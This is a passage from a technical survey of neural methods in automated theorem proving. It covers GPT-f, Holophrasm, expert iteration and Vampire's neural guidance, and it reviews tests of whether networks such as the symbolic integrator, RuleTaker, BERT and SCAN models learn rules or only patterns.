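All these comparisons test a guided strategy against a single unguided one. In practice, provers run a portfolio of different strategies in turn, each for part of the available time, and the portfolio may have solved the problems that the network adds anyway. E's developers have thoroughly tested about 1,615 strategies and kept 420 of them, according to Sutcliffe's proceedings.

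Chvalovský and colleagues tested this by running a 20-day automatic search for new strategies twice, once without networks and once with them. The search without networks found 569 strategies, which together solved 12,720 TPTP problems. The search with networks found 244 strategies, which together solved 13,195. The two sets combined solved 13,247, only 4.1 per cent more than the unguided strategies alone.

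The gain is larger when time is short. After about 12 seconds, which is as long as a user is likely to allow, a schedule that draws on both sets solves 76.1 per cent of the problems, compared with 67.8 per cent for the best schedule without networks. That is about 12 per cent more problems. These results probably overstate the networks' benefit somewhat, because the networks had trained on the same TPTP problems. Chvalovský and colleagues reply that a network can only keep solving new training problems from round to round if it generalizes. That is true of the new problems, but the network may still have memorized some that it had already solved.

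The world championship limits this kind of memorizing. Its rules forbid storing information about individual problems, and the organizers reorder the formulas and prefer problems that entrants haven't seen, until these make up half of each category. Vampire won all eight categories in 2025, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025). Suda, who had prepared its portfolio, named adding neural-guided strategies as a goal for the following year. In July 2026 Vampire again won every theorem-proving category, according to FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026). Because Vampire had won every category in 2025 without neural-guided strategies, the 2026 wins can't show how much a network adds.

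Other entrants in 2026 still used simpler methods. E's clause selection mostly relied on counting symbols. Drodi, written by the amateur programmer Oscar Contreras, learns clause selection from successful proofs without a neural network. It ignores the names of functions and records only how many arguments each one takes and how closely it is connected to the goal. Contreras gave up this detail so that the same learned data would work on any kind of problem. Drodi uses the data in two categories of the competition.

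## Training a network to write proof steps and learn from its own proofs

The networks that guide E and Vampire score clauses that the prover has already derived. But some proof steps need an expression that appears nowhere in the goal, and there are infinitely many expressions, so no program can list them all for a network to score. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, suggested that this was a major weakness of automatic provers compared with people, and they trained a language model at OpenAI to write such steps out in full.

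### A proof that 3 + 2 = 5

Metamath is a system for writing formal proofs, with a proof checker and a large library that builds mathematics from the axioms of set theory. It has only one kind of proof step. The prover picks an axiom or an earlier theorem and replaces its variables with expressions so that its conclusion matches the goal. The hypotheses, with the same replacements, become the new goals. If there are none, the goal is proved.

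Metamath defines 2 as 1 + 1, 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. Its library's proof that 3 + 2 = 5, shown in Metamath Proof Explorer's *3p2e5* (2004), has 11 steps. Three of them use the theorem that if A = B and C = B, then A = C. To match the goal, A has to be 3 + 2 and C has to be 5. But B does not occur in the theorem's conclusion, so matching does not determine it.

| Goal | Term supplied for B | New goals |
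|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 | 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 5 = 4 + 1 |
| 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 | (3 + 1) + 1 | 3 + 2 = (3 + 1) + 1 and 4 + 1 = (3 + 1) + 1 |
| 3 + 2 = (3 + 1) + 1 | 3 + (1 + 1) | 3 + 2 = 3 + (1 + 1) and (3 + 1) + 1 = 3 + (1 + 1) |

The goal 5 = 4 + 1 is the definition of 5, and the remaining goals follow from the definitions of 4 and 2 and the associative law. The prover could legally have chosen any other B. If B is 17, the prover has to show that 3 + 2 = 17, which is false. If B is 5, one of the new goals is the same as the original goal.

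A prover can find B mechanically in this example, although Polu and Sutskever wrote that a suitable B "can hardly be discovered mechanically". It can leave B blank until a later match fills it in, just as Prolog found Homer for Z in the grandfather proof. The goal 5 = B matches the definition of 5, which makes B equal to 4 + 1. Conventional provers can build more complicated terms this way. Carneiro, Brown and Urban (2023), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath*, report that two of them proved that the geometric mean of two, three or four positive numbers is at most their arithmetic mean, which required constructing the list of numbers to which a general lemma applies. But a blank usually matches many things, and every match opens another branch of the search.

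Such steps are common. Whalen (2016), in *Holophrasm*, counted 1.2 million proof steps in the Metamath training data, and 426,000 of them used a theorem with at least one variable that the goal does not determine.

### Separate networks for the theorem and the term

Holophrasm divides the work among three networks. The first chooses the theorem to apply by comparing vectors, much as *DeepMath* did for premise selection. This network ranked the theorem used in the human proof first in 55.3 per cent of test steps and among the top 20 in 87.4 per cent.

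The second network is a sequence-to-sequence model that writes the missing terms, using beam search. When it was given the right theorem, its first answer matched the human proof 39.1 per cent of the time, and one of its top 20 answers did 57.5 per cent of the time. If the two networks' errors were independent, their first answers would both be right in about one step in five.

The third network estimates whether a goal is provable. It was right 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for always answering "no".

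Holophrasm's search builds a tree in which goals and steps alternate. One successful step proves a goal, but a step succeeds only if all the new goals it creates are proved. The program scores each step by its least promising goal and works on that goal first. It proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems, or 14.3 per cent, and 45.1 per cent of the test theorems among the first 5,000 in the library. The program could make up to 10,000 passes through the tree in five minutes, but half of the proofs it found took 17 passes or fewer.

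Wang and Deng saw a shortage of training data as the main obstacle. They estimated that a graduate student in computer science can take months to master a formal language and then days to formalize one page of a textbook. In *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020), they built MetaGen, which generates new theorems along with their proofs. This is much easier than proving a given theorem, because the generator doesn't have to reach a particular statement. Lample and Charton's backward generator had used the same asymmetry by choosing the integral first.

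MetaGen makes new theorems by joining pieces of existing proofs. If one proof shows that x = 1 when x² = 1 and x > 0, and another shows that x > 0 when x³ > 0, MetaGen can combine them to prove that x = 1 when x² = 1 and x³ > 0. It takes hypotheses only from existing proofs, because otherwise it might assume something like 1 = 2, from which anything follows. One version, MetaGen-IL (for imitation learning), uses networks trained on human proofs to choose the pieces, so that the new theorems resemble those that people write.

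Wang and Deng trained Holophrasm on the human proofs and 10 million synthetic ones, and it proved 600 of the 2,720 test theorems. Without the synthetic proofs, their version proved 557. They attributed the larger gain, from Whalen's 388 to 557, to faster hardware. Synthetic data looked more valuable when human proofs were scarce. With a tenth of the human proofs, Holophrasm proved 454 theorems. Adding a million synthetic proofs raised this to 472, almost as many as the 476 it proved with twice as many human proofs.

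### One network that writes the whole step

Polu and Sutskever's prover, GPT-f, replaces the three networks with a single transformer of the same design as OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. All the transformer does is continue a piece of text. The training data came from about 38,000 theorems in the Metamath library, whose proofs contain about 3 million steps. Polu and Sutskever set aside about 1,000 theorems to compare versions of the system and another 1,000 for a final test.

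Each training example is a line of text made up of the word GOAL, the goal, the word PROOFSTEP, the step and a marker that ends the text. The first step of the proof above has these parts:

| Part of the line | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | (3 + 2) = 5 |
| Theorem to apply | from A = B and C = B, infer A = C |
| Substitutions | A is (3 + 2), B is (4 + 1), C is 5 |

To get a new step, the program gives the network the text up to the word PROOFSTEP, and the network writes the rest. It writes the term 4 + 1 as part of that text, so it needs no separate component to produce the term.

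The network also writes out the theorem's statement in full instead of its name. Polu (2020), in *GPT-f paper*, a discussion with users of the proof system Lean, said that this helped the learning a lot because statements and substitutions look alike. The program looks up the statement in a table of the theorems that come earlier in the library, and rejects the step if it isn't there. GPT-f therefore has no premise selection and relies on what the network remembers of the library. Jason Rute, another participant, said that the network might have memorized the theorems or might be describing the kind of theorem it needs, and thought that both were probably true.

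Examples of the network's proofs support this. In one theorem, n and (n + 1)/2 are both natural numbers, and the task is to prove that n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. The first step needs two intermediate statements that the goal does not supply. The network wrote that (n − 1)/2 is a natural number and that n equals twice (n − 1)/2, plus 1, which amounts to choosing m = (n − 1)/2. In another proof, the network supplied an intermediate statement that was one side of an equivalence in the library, and Polu and Sutskever attributed this to memory.

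The search for a proof works as follows:

1. Put the theorem in a queue of open goals.
2. Take the goal with the highest score and sample 32 steps for it from the network, so that more probable steps turn up more often.
3. Discard duplicates and any steps that the proof checker rejects. Apply the others and add their new goals to the queue. A goal's score is the product of the probabilities of the steps that led to it.
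4. Repeat from step 2 until the proof is complete or the program has expanded 128 goals.

If one step has probability 0.5 and leads to a goal whose own best step has probability 0.4, the resulting goals score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The search therefore tries a goal one step from the theorem that scores 0.3 first. Scores can only fall as paths get longer, so the search tends to cover the early alternatives before it goes deep.

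The program made four such attempts at each theorem. Testing one version of the larger network on the 1,000 comparison theorems took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor.

### Size, pretraining and a hundred sums

Polu and Sutskever compared networks of different sizes, with and without pretraining. General pretraining used 260 billion tokens of web text. Some networks then trained on another 16 billion tokens, either program code alone or an equal mix of code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from a mathematics website. The table gives the percentage of comparison theorems proved in four attempts.

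| Pretraining | 160 million weights | 700 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 31.6 |
| Web text | 32.3 | 39.6 |
| Web text, then code | 33.6 | 41.6 |
| Web text, then mathematics and code | 34.8 | 42.6 |

Without pretraining, a network with more than four times as many weights scored only 2.6 points higher. Pretraining on mathematics added 5.8 points for the smaller network and 11.0 for the larger one, so size mattered mainly when the network had enough general text to learn from. A network with 1.5 billion weights did no better than the one with 700 million. Polu and Sutskever suggested that 3 million proof steps might be too few for a network that large.

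It is less clear what the network learned from pretraining. Most of the gain came from ordinary web text. Polu and Sutskever acknowledged that much of what transferred may be shallow, such as familiarity with syntax, but they took the advantage of pretraining on mathematics over code as a hint that the network learned more than that. This is weak evidence, because the advantage is 1 point for the larger network, or about ten theorems. Rute wondered whether the network was learning terminology and how to match brackets, or had memorized common proofs.

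Metamath lacks the commands that Lean and similar systems have for proving an arithmetic fact in one step, so a proof that adds two nine-digit numbers takes 48 steps on average. With no special training, the larger network proved 12 per cent of such sums. After Polu and Sutskever added 100 automatically generated proofs of sums to the training data, it proved 76 per cent of new ones. For equations in algebra, such as (AA)² = A²AA, adding 100 generated proofs raised the score from 7 to 82 per cent.

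The 100 examples are far fewer than Zaremba and Sutskever's network needed to learn addition, but they contain 4,541 proof steps, each with its goal written out, and the checker immediately rejects a wrong digit. The test sums had no more digits than the training sums, so the result doesn't show that the network could add longer numbers.

### Training on what the search finds

Up to this point, GPT-f's training proofs came from people or hand-written programs. It can also produce its own, because the checker guarantees that any proof it finds is correct. This procedure, which Suda later used to train Vampire's network, is called expert iteration:

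1. Train the network on the proofs available.
2. Use it to search for proofs of many theorems.
3. Add the proofs found to the training data.
4. Train again, and repeat from step 2 with the improved network.

The procedure works because a network combined with a search does better than the network alone, so the network can learn by imitating the combination. Suppose a proof needs three steps, and the network gives each a probability of 2 per cent. The chance that a given step appears among 32 samples is 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent. If the search expands the right goals, it finds all three steps in about 11 per cent of attempts. Now suppose training on this proof and others like it raises each probability to 10 per cent. The search then finds all three in about 90 per cent of attempts, and can start to reach proofs that need a fourth unlikely step.

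Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, had already run a loop of this kind without any human proofs. Their prover builds one proof attempt at a time, as Goller's Setheo does. They took out the rule that made it try all shorter proofs before longer ones, and replaced it with a method from programs that play Go. At each branch, the search picks the option with the highest value of

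w/n + c · p · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has already tried the option, w is the sum of the results, N is the number of visits to the branch, p is the learned probability of the option, and c is a constant, set to 2. The first part favours options that have done well, while the second favours options that look promising but have had few tries.

Suppose option A has had 50 tries with an average result of 0.6, and its p is 0.2. Option B has had 2 tries with an average of 0.3, and its p is 0.5. The formula gives 0.71 for A and 1.71 for B, so the search tries B. If B still averages 0.3 after 32 tries, its score falls to 0.67, below A's 0.72, and the search tries A again.

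The "result" of a try estimates how close it is to a proof. Before any training, this was 0.95 raised to the number of goals still open. After each round, Kaliszyk and colleagues trained two predictors. The policy learned p from how often the search chose each option. The value function learned to estimate the chance of success, with a target close to 1 for states in a successful search and 0 for states in a failed one. Both predictors were sets of decision trees that used hand-made features. The group had briefly tried neural networks, which were slower and did not seem significantly better.

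They trained the prover on 29,272 Mizar problems and tested it on 3,252 others, with a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem. The ordinary prover solved 1,143 of the test problems. The new prover solved 804 before any training, 1,354 after one round and 1,624 after five, which is 42.1 per cent more than the ordinary prover. Five more rounds did not improve the result.

The comparison is by number of inferences, and the trained prover took about four times as long to make each one. This probably explains only a small part of its lead, because when Kaliszyk and colleagues allowed the ordinary prover ten times as many inferences, it solved only 16 per cent more problems in the whole collection. A more serious limit is that stronger provers had already solved every problem in the collection, so the loop improved a weak prover without proving any new theorems.

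Kaliszyk and colleagues also measured what each predictor contributed, on a smaller set of 2,003 problems. The untrained prover solved 770. The best round with only a learned policy solved 1,087, the best with only a learned value function solved 856, and the two together solved 1,235.

### GPT-f's value function

The scores in GPT-f's original queue measure how likely the network was to take a path, not how likely the goals at the end of it are to be proved. Polu and Sutskever trained the same network to estimate the second probability too. After a round of searches on the training theorems, they made new examples, each pairing a goal with the letter P if the search had proved it or N if it had not. The probability the network gives to P is its estimate of how likely the goal is to be proved.

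One step may create several goals, and the proof needs all of them. The value of each is therefore the product of the estimates for all the goals from that step:

V(g) = Π f(g′)

where g′ runs over g and its sibling goals, and f is the estimated probability of P. Two goals at 0.9 and 0.8 both get a value of 0.72. If the second were at 0.1, both would get 0.09, and the search would turn to other steps. This way of ordering the queue also allows the search to go deep when the goals on a path look provable.

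The table shows the percentage of comparison theorems proved after each round. In the rows marked "new proofs only", the network trained on the proofs it had found but did not learn a value function.

| Network | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights, new proofs only | 34.8 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| 160 million weights, with value function | 34.8 | 39.3 | 40.7 |
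| 700 million weights, new proofs only | 42.6 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 700 million weights, with value function | 42.6 | 44.6 | 47.2 |

The larger network gained almost nothing from its own proofs, and nearly all its improvement came with the value function. This may be because the network had already trained on human proofs of the same theorems, so its own proofs added little information about which steps to take. Its failed attempts, which only the value function used, may have added more.

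Polu and Sutskever thought more rounds would have raised the score further, but they stopped at two because each round required searching for a proof of every training theorem, which took about 20,000 hours on a graphics processor. Training the network itself took only 500 to 1,000 hours, according to Polu. Christian Szegedy, who worked on a rival prover called HOList, said his group had tried a very similar system at the beginning of 2020. Its results were comparable to those of their existing prover, but it needed so much more computation that they could not justify using it. Provers from 2022 on, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, nevertheless kept some form of the loop.

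### How the loop goes wrong

Overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely, did little harm and sometimes even helped when Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f once on human proofs. But it badly damaged repeated training on data from the network's own proof searches. Their explanation is that an overfitted network is too confident about the training theorems, so it explores less when it searches for proofs of them to make new data.

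This could happen because of how the search samples steps. If the network has memorized the human proof and gives its next step a probability of 99 per cent, all 32 samples are the same step about 73 per cent of the time. When they are, the search follows the human proof to the end, finds nothing new and produces few failed goals for the value function to learn from. Polu and Sutskever avoided this by stopping training as soon as the error on held-out theorems stopped falling.

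A different problem is that a goal labelled as a failure may still be provable. GPT-f's N means only that the search ran out of time. Kaliszyk and colleagues gave the value 0 to every recorded state of a failed search, but every problem in their collection had a known proof, so at least the starting point of each of those searches was provable. Holophrasm's third network had a similar weakness. Its negative examples were goals that the other two networks had suggested and the human proof had not used, and nobody had checked whether they were provable.

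These labels are defensible because the search has limited time and should spend it on goals the current prover can finish, and N is a fair record of that. But the record goes out of date as the prover improves. Wrong labels can also persist, because the search avoids goals with a low value and so has little chance of proving them and correcting the label. GPT-f partly guards against this by labelling every goal from the human proofs as P and keeping P when a goal has both labels. Kaliszyk and colleagues trained on the data from all earlier rounds, which kept the old zeros in use. This may be one reason their prover stopped improving after the fifth round, though they did not test it.

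### How much came from learning and how much from search

For the final test, Polu and Sutskever gave GPT-f 32 attempts per theorem instead of 4 and let it expand 256 goals per attempt instead of 128. The table lists the gains in order, again measured on the comparison theorems.

| Change | Percentage proved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights, no pretraining | 29.0 | – |
| 700 million weights | 31.6 | 2.6 |
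| Pretraining on web text, mathematics and code | 42.6 | 11.0 |
| Two rounds of value-function training | 47.2 | 4.6 |
| More attempts and larger searches | 56.5 | 9.3 |

About two thirds of the total gain came from changes to the network and one third from extra search with the same network. These two sources overlap somewhat, because the network learned the value function that directs the search, and even the result in the first row used up to 16,384 sampled steps per theorem.

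Nearly all the gain in the last row came from the extra attempts. With four attempts, doubling the size of the search raised the score only from 47.2 to 47.3. After that, each doubling of the number of attempts added between 2.5 and 4 points. This is probably because a new attempt samples new first steps for the theorem, while a larger search mostly extends a tree that started badly.

GPT-f proved 56.22 per cent of the 1,000 theorems kept for the final test. Polu and Sutskever compared this with 21.16 per cent for MetaGen-IL, the previous best, though Wang and Deng's own final figure is 22.06 per cent. With only two attempts per theorem, GPT-f proved 42.9 per cent of the comparison theorems, so most of its lead doesn't depend on the largest searches. But GPT-f had more than 2,000 times as many weights as MetaGen-IL's networks and used much more computing per theorem. Wang and Deng warned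 that the results may not be directly comparable, because the two groups appear to have used different versions of the library.

Carneiro and colleagues later translated the Metamath library for conventional provers, which allows a comparison with GPT-f. Given only the facts that the human proof used, these provers together proved 68 per cent of the theorems. When Vampire used facts chosen by a simple learning method, it proved 30 per cent in a minute with the best setting, and 36 per cent with seven settings together. GPT-f also had to find its facts in the whole library, so its 56 per cent compares well with Vampire's results, although it used hours on a graphics processor while Vampire used minutes on an ordinary one.

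### Shorter proofs for the library

Some of GPT-f's proofs were shorter than the ones in the library. Polu and Sutskever checked that these used no additional axioms and submitted 23 of them, which the Metamath community accepted. They asked six experts and found no earlier case of a deep-learning system contributing to a library of formal mathematics.

Polu (2020), in *Deep Learning powered proof shortening*, a discussion with Metamath users, said that the prover had access only to the statements of these theorems. It found the shorter proofs during routine tests on theorems held out of training. Alexander van der Vekens, who had written four of the original proofs as a beginner, compared them with the new ones. One proof went from 33 essential steps to 16, and another from 16 to 10. In each case, most of the reduction came from using a single existing theorem that the original proof had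 not used. The community had recently run its own program for shortening proofs across the whole library, but it had not found these shorter versions.

This is good evidence that GPT-f could find what it needed in a large library, and weaker evidence that it could discover new mathematics. The day after the announcement, another user, Benoît, found an even shorter version of one of the new proofs. Benoît also suggested two harder theorems, and GPT-f failed to prove either over a weekend. Polu thought the proof of one was too long for it. The proof of the other depends on a lemma that the library hardly uses anywhere else, and GPT-f has to prove that lemma from scratch unless it happens to write out the lemma's exact statement.

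## Testing whether the network learned the rule

A proof checker can confirm one proof, and differentiation can confirm one integral, but neither shows whether the network will get the next question of the same kind right. Most networks in the Neural GPU experiments added random numbers well but failed on long carries, because the random numbers they were trained on rarely produce them. Such a network has learned a pattern in its training data that gives the same answer as the rule on nearly every question of that kind. A test drawn from the same source as the training data can't distinguish the pattern from the rule, so the test needs questions on which the two differ, such as sums with long carries.

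### The integrator on easy problems

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) wrote such questions for Lample and Charton's integrator in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*. They used the released network, which had been trained on all three kinds of problem and solved over 95 per cent of each kind in the usual tests.

Welleck and colleagues began with functions that any calculus student can integrate. For example, the integral of k₁cos(k₂x) is (k₁/k₂)sin(k₂x), whatever the two numbers are. For each of seven such families of functions, they drew 1,000 sets of numbers up to 100. The table gives the percentage of problems that the network failed.

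| Function | First answer wrong | All 50 candidates wrong |
|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁ln(k₂x) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| k₁exp(k₂x) | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| k₁sin(k₂x) | 29.7 | 6.6 |
| k₁cos(k₂x) | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| k₁tan(k₂x) | 24.2 | 13.9 |

The network always integrated k₁x correctly, which requires dividing by 2, but it often failed on k₁x⁴², which requires dividing by 43. For example, it integrated 26x⁴² correctly but gave 8x⁴³ for 88x⁴², where the answer is (88/43)x⁴³. It had no trouble with logarithms, probably because integrating them only requires copying their two coefficients into a fixed formula.

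The network even failed to integrate some constants. The integral of −136 is −136x, but the network wrote x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. Welleck and colleagues suspected that writing answers in this roundabout form made it harder for the network to apply the rule consistently.

Next they tested the rule that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. They collected functions that the network had integrated correctly, added them together, and asked for the integral of the sum. These are the percentages of first answers that were wrong:

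| Functions added | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functions with coefficients, such as 14cos(58x) | 29.2 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| Powers, such as x²⁰⁹ | 84.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary problems from the validation set | 15.0 | 43.6 | 79.2 |

For example, the network integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205.

The 85 per cent figure for powers is the most striking, but it is also the least fair, because the exponents went up to 1,000 and over 99 per cent of the positive whole numbers in the training data were below 100. The last row is better evidence. Its functions came from the kind of problem the network was trained on, and Welleck and colleagues left out long ones so that the sums stayed within the lengths seen in training. The network still failed on about one pair in seven.

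The network also failed more often on problems longer than those it was trained on. The training functions had up to 15 operators, and on new problems of that size its first answer was wrong 1.6 per cent of the time. The failure rate rose to 10.7 per cent at 20 operators, 37.1 per cent at 30 and 59.2 per cent at 35.

Welleck and colleagues also automated the search for failures. Their program makes small random changes to a set of problems, keeps those that the network fails, and repeats. It typically needed three or four rounds of about four minutes each to collect 1,000 failures. One was 2x⁴² + 22, although the network could integrate 2x⁴² + 21. Some of the other failures are weaker evidence. For instance, the integral of 169sin(4x)/x requires a special function that the training data never included, a problem Davis had already pointed out in general terms.

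### Was it the search or the network?

Beam search can discard the correct answer before it finishes. To check whether this caused an error, one can compare the probabilities the network gives to the correct answer and to the wrong answer the search returned. If the correct answer has the higher probability, the search caused the error. If it has the lower probability, even a perfect search would return a wrong answer.

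Welleck and colleagues widened the beam to 500 candidates on the simple functions. In the cases that still failed, the network gave its top candidate, a wrong answer, an average probability of 0.94, and all 500 together accounted for 99.4 per cent of the total. A correct answer outside the list could therefore have had a probability of at most about 0.006. When the list did include a correct answer, it was often near the bottom, where probabilities were around 0.0000035.

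They also looked at forward problems from the validation set, which had recorded correct answers. In 91.6 per cent of the cases where the network's first answer was wrong, it gave the recorded answer a lower probability than the wrong one. This figure may be somewhat too high as a measure of the network's own errors, because an integral can be written in many ways and the network may have given another correct form a higher probability than the recorded one.

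Checking more candidates hides many of these errors. With 500 candidates instead of one, the failure rate on k₁exp(k₂x) fell from about 30 per cent to about 3. This is a good solution for a user who wants an integral, but it is poor evidence that the network has learned to divide, since a long enough list of guesses will often include the right number. It also takes much longer. Checking one candidate for each of 3,000 sums of powers took about five minutes, while checking 50 took over two hours and still left most of the sums unsolved.

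### Rules stated in English

The integrator had to work out the rules of calculus from examples, so its failures might reflect the difficulty of finding the rules. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, removed that difficulty by putting the rules in the question. A typical question gives the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and rough people are green, along with a dozen or so irrelevant sentences. The network, RuleTaker, has to say whether Bob is green. A statement that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

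A program generated the questions, worked out the answers and turned everything into simple English. Clark and colleagues then trained copies of RoBERTa, a transformer already pretrained on large amounts of text, on about 70,000 examples each. They sorted the questions by depth, the number of rules chained together in the shortest proof. Bob's question has a depth of 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth for networks trained up to different depths. Random guessing would score 50%.

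| Depths in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 100 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| Up to 1 | 100 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| Up to 2 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| Up to 3 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

The network in the top row scored far below chance on deep questions because it had learned to answer "false" unless the text stated the claim outright, and the correct answer to most deep questions is "true". The bottom row is the best evidence that a network learned the rule. We would not expect a network that had only memorized what proofs of depth 1, 2 and 3 look like to get depth 5 right.

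The network did less well on other tests. Clark and colleagues took statements that it had correctly called true and deleted a sentence that the proof needed. The answer should then have changed to false, and it did so 81 per cent of the time. In the other cases the network still called the statement true, which a theorem prover would never do. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, the answer correctly stayed the same over 99 per cent of the time.

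The researchers also tested the networks on rules written by people. The networks solved a well-known logic puzzle about birds almost perfectly. On a set of rules about electric circuits, the network trained on the deepest questions got only 76.7 per cent right, while the one trained on questions up to depth 1 got 97.5. The researchers traced nearly all the failures to one kind of question, which their generator had hardly ever produced. Replacing every word in the training and test questions with a random one lowered accuracy from 99.3 to 83.3 per cent, although the logic was unchanged, so pretraining on normal text had contributed a good deal to the networks' accuracy.

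Clark and colleagues said only that the network reliably reproduced the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner, and they left open whether this was reasoning.

### The same problems, sampled twice

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how reliable that was using BERT, an earlier pretrained transformer. The problems resemble RuleTaker's but are simpler. Each has up to 30 adjectives, some facts such as "Alice is happy", and up to 120 rules with one to three conditions. BERT has to decide whether one more adjective applies to Alice.

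"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" begins by showing that BERT could in principle solve these logic problems. With its weights set by hand, one layer reads the problem and each later layer carries out one round of inference, marking as true every adjective whose conditions are already true. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, so a trained BERT's failures on those problems could not come from a lack of capacity.

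Zhang and colleagues then generated training data in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives are true. The answers-first method randomly assigns true or false to each adjective, then picks facts and rules that agree with those answers. Both methods can produce any problem of this kind, and the correct procedure for solving a problem is the same whichever method produced it. They trained one network on each set of 560,000 examples and tested both networks on both sets.

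| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Training a network on both sets of data didn't fix this. The network did nearly perfectly on both, but Zhang and colleagues then changed the answers-first method slightly, so that conclusions had more alternative proofs. On the new problems of depth 6, its accuracy was 55.2 per cent.

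Their explanation is that BERT relied on statistical cues. The simplest cue is the number of rules. Adding a rule to a problem can make more conclusions provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more likely to have true answers. In the rules-first data, 92.7 per cent of the problems with 80 rules were true. A network can therefore do well on such problems without applying any rules. This cue comes from the logic itself, not from careless data collection, but its strength depends on the method used to generate the problems, so a network that relies on it will make mistakes when the generator changes.

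To test the explanation, they made a new rules-first set in which, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules did not help predict the answer. At depth 6, the old network scored 88.3 per cent on this set, down from 95.5. A network trained on the new set did better on the answers-first problems than the old one, scoring 68.1 per cent at depth 6 compared with 57.3.

Removing every cue is harder. When a problem in the rules-first data has 15 facts, the answer is true 90.8 per cent of the time. Balancing true and false answers among these problems means generating at least 5.5 times as many examples and discarding most of them. The factor rises to 20 if the rules also have a certain average length, and to 55.6 if there are also exactly 58 rules. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could remove all such cues, and that learning to reason from data is therefore difficult.

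The experiment shows clearly that the network used the number of rules as a cue. It is weaker evidence that cues explain the whole failure, because removing this one closed only about a quarter of the gap at depth 6, and the rest of the explanation depends on cues that nobody removed. The rules-first network also got 99.3 per cent of the answers-first problems right at depth 2, so it had learned something about short chains that carried over. The network had to answer at once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model writes out each inference before answering.

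### SCAN and the word "jump"

The best-known test of systematic generalization uses commands instead of logic. *Generalization without systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small language in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP and "jump left" means turn left, then JUMP. It has 13 words, including "and", "after", "opposite" and "around", and 20,910 possible commands. A network reads a command and writes the sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network several times each. Like an LSTM, these networks read one word at a time.

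The networks' performance depended on how the researchers divided the commands between training and testing. The table gives the accuracy of the best design for each split.

| Commands kept for testing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8 |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3 |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2 |

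For the last two rows, the networks saw the tested phrase only on its own, though very often, and saw every other verb in all its combinations. Someone who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean also knows what "jump twice" means, but the networks almost never worked this out. The two rows probably differ because the turning action also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen how it combines with other actions, whereas they had only ever seen JUMP by itself.

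Oddly, one network understood "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no mind would have gaps of roughly this kind. Lake and Baroni ruled out search errors as the main cause, because the networks nearly always gave their own wrong answers a higher probability than the correct ones. Telling a network the correct length of the answer helped with long commands, raising the best network's accuracy from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, but didn't solve the problem.

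Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" test may be too demanding, because a network has little evidence that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". They therefore added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combined "jump" commands was 38.3 per cent with 8 different examples in training, 77.8 with 16 and 88.4 with 32. The networks generalized better as they saw more examples, but someone who had grasped the rule would have needed none.

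Several later papers questioned what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that it doesn't always capture the generalization it was built to test, and that networks that do well on it can do badly on the reverse task of turning actions into commands. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) points out that a SCAN command already spells out what to do, so a model never has to work out a plan from a goal. Performance also depends heavily on the training data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that a transformer's accuracy on new sentence structures in COGS, a related test, rose from about 2 per cent to above 90 when it was trained on a greater variety of structures.

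### Training for systematicity

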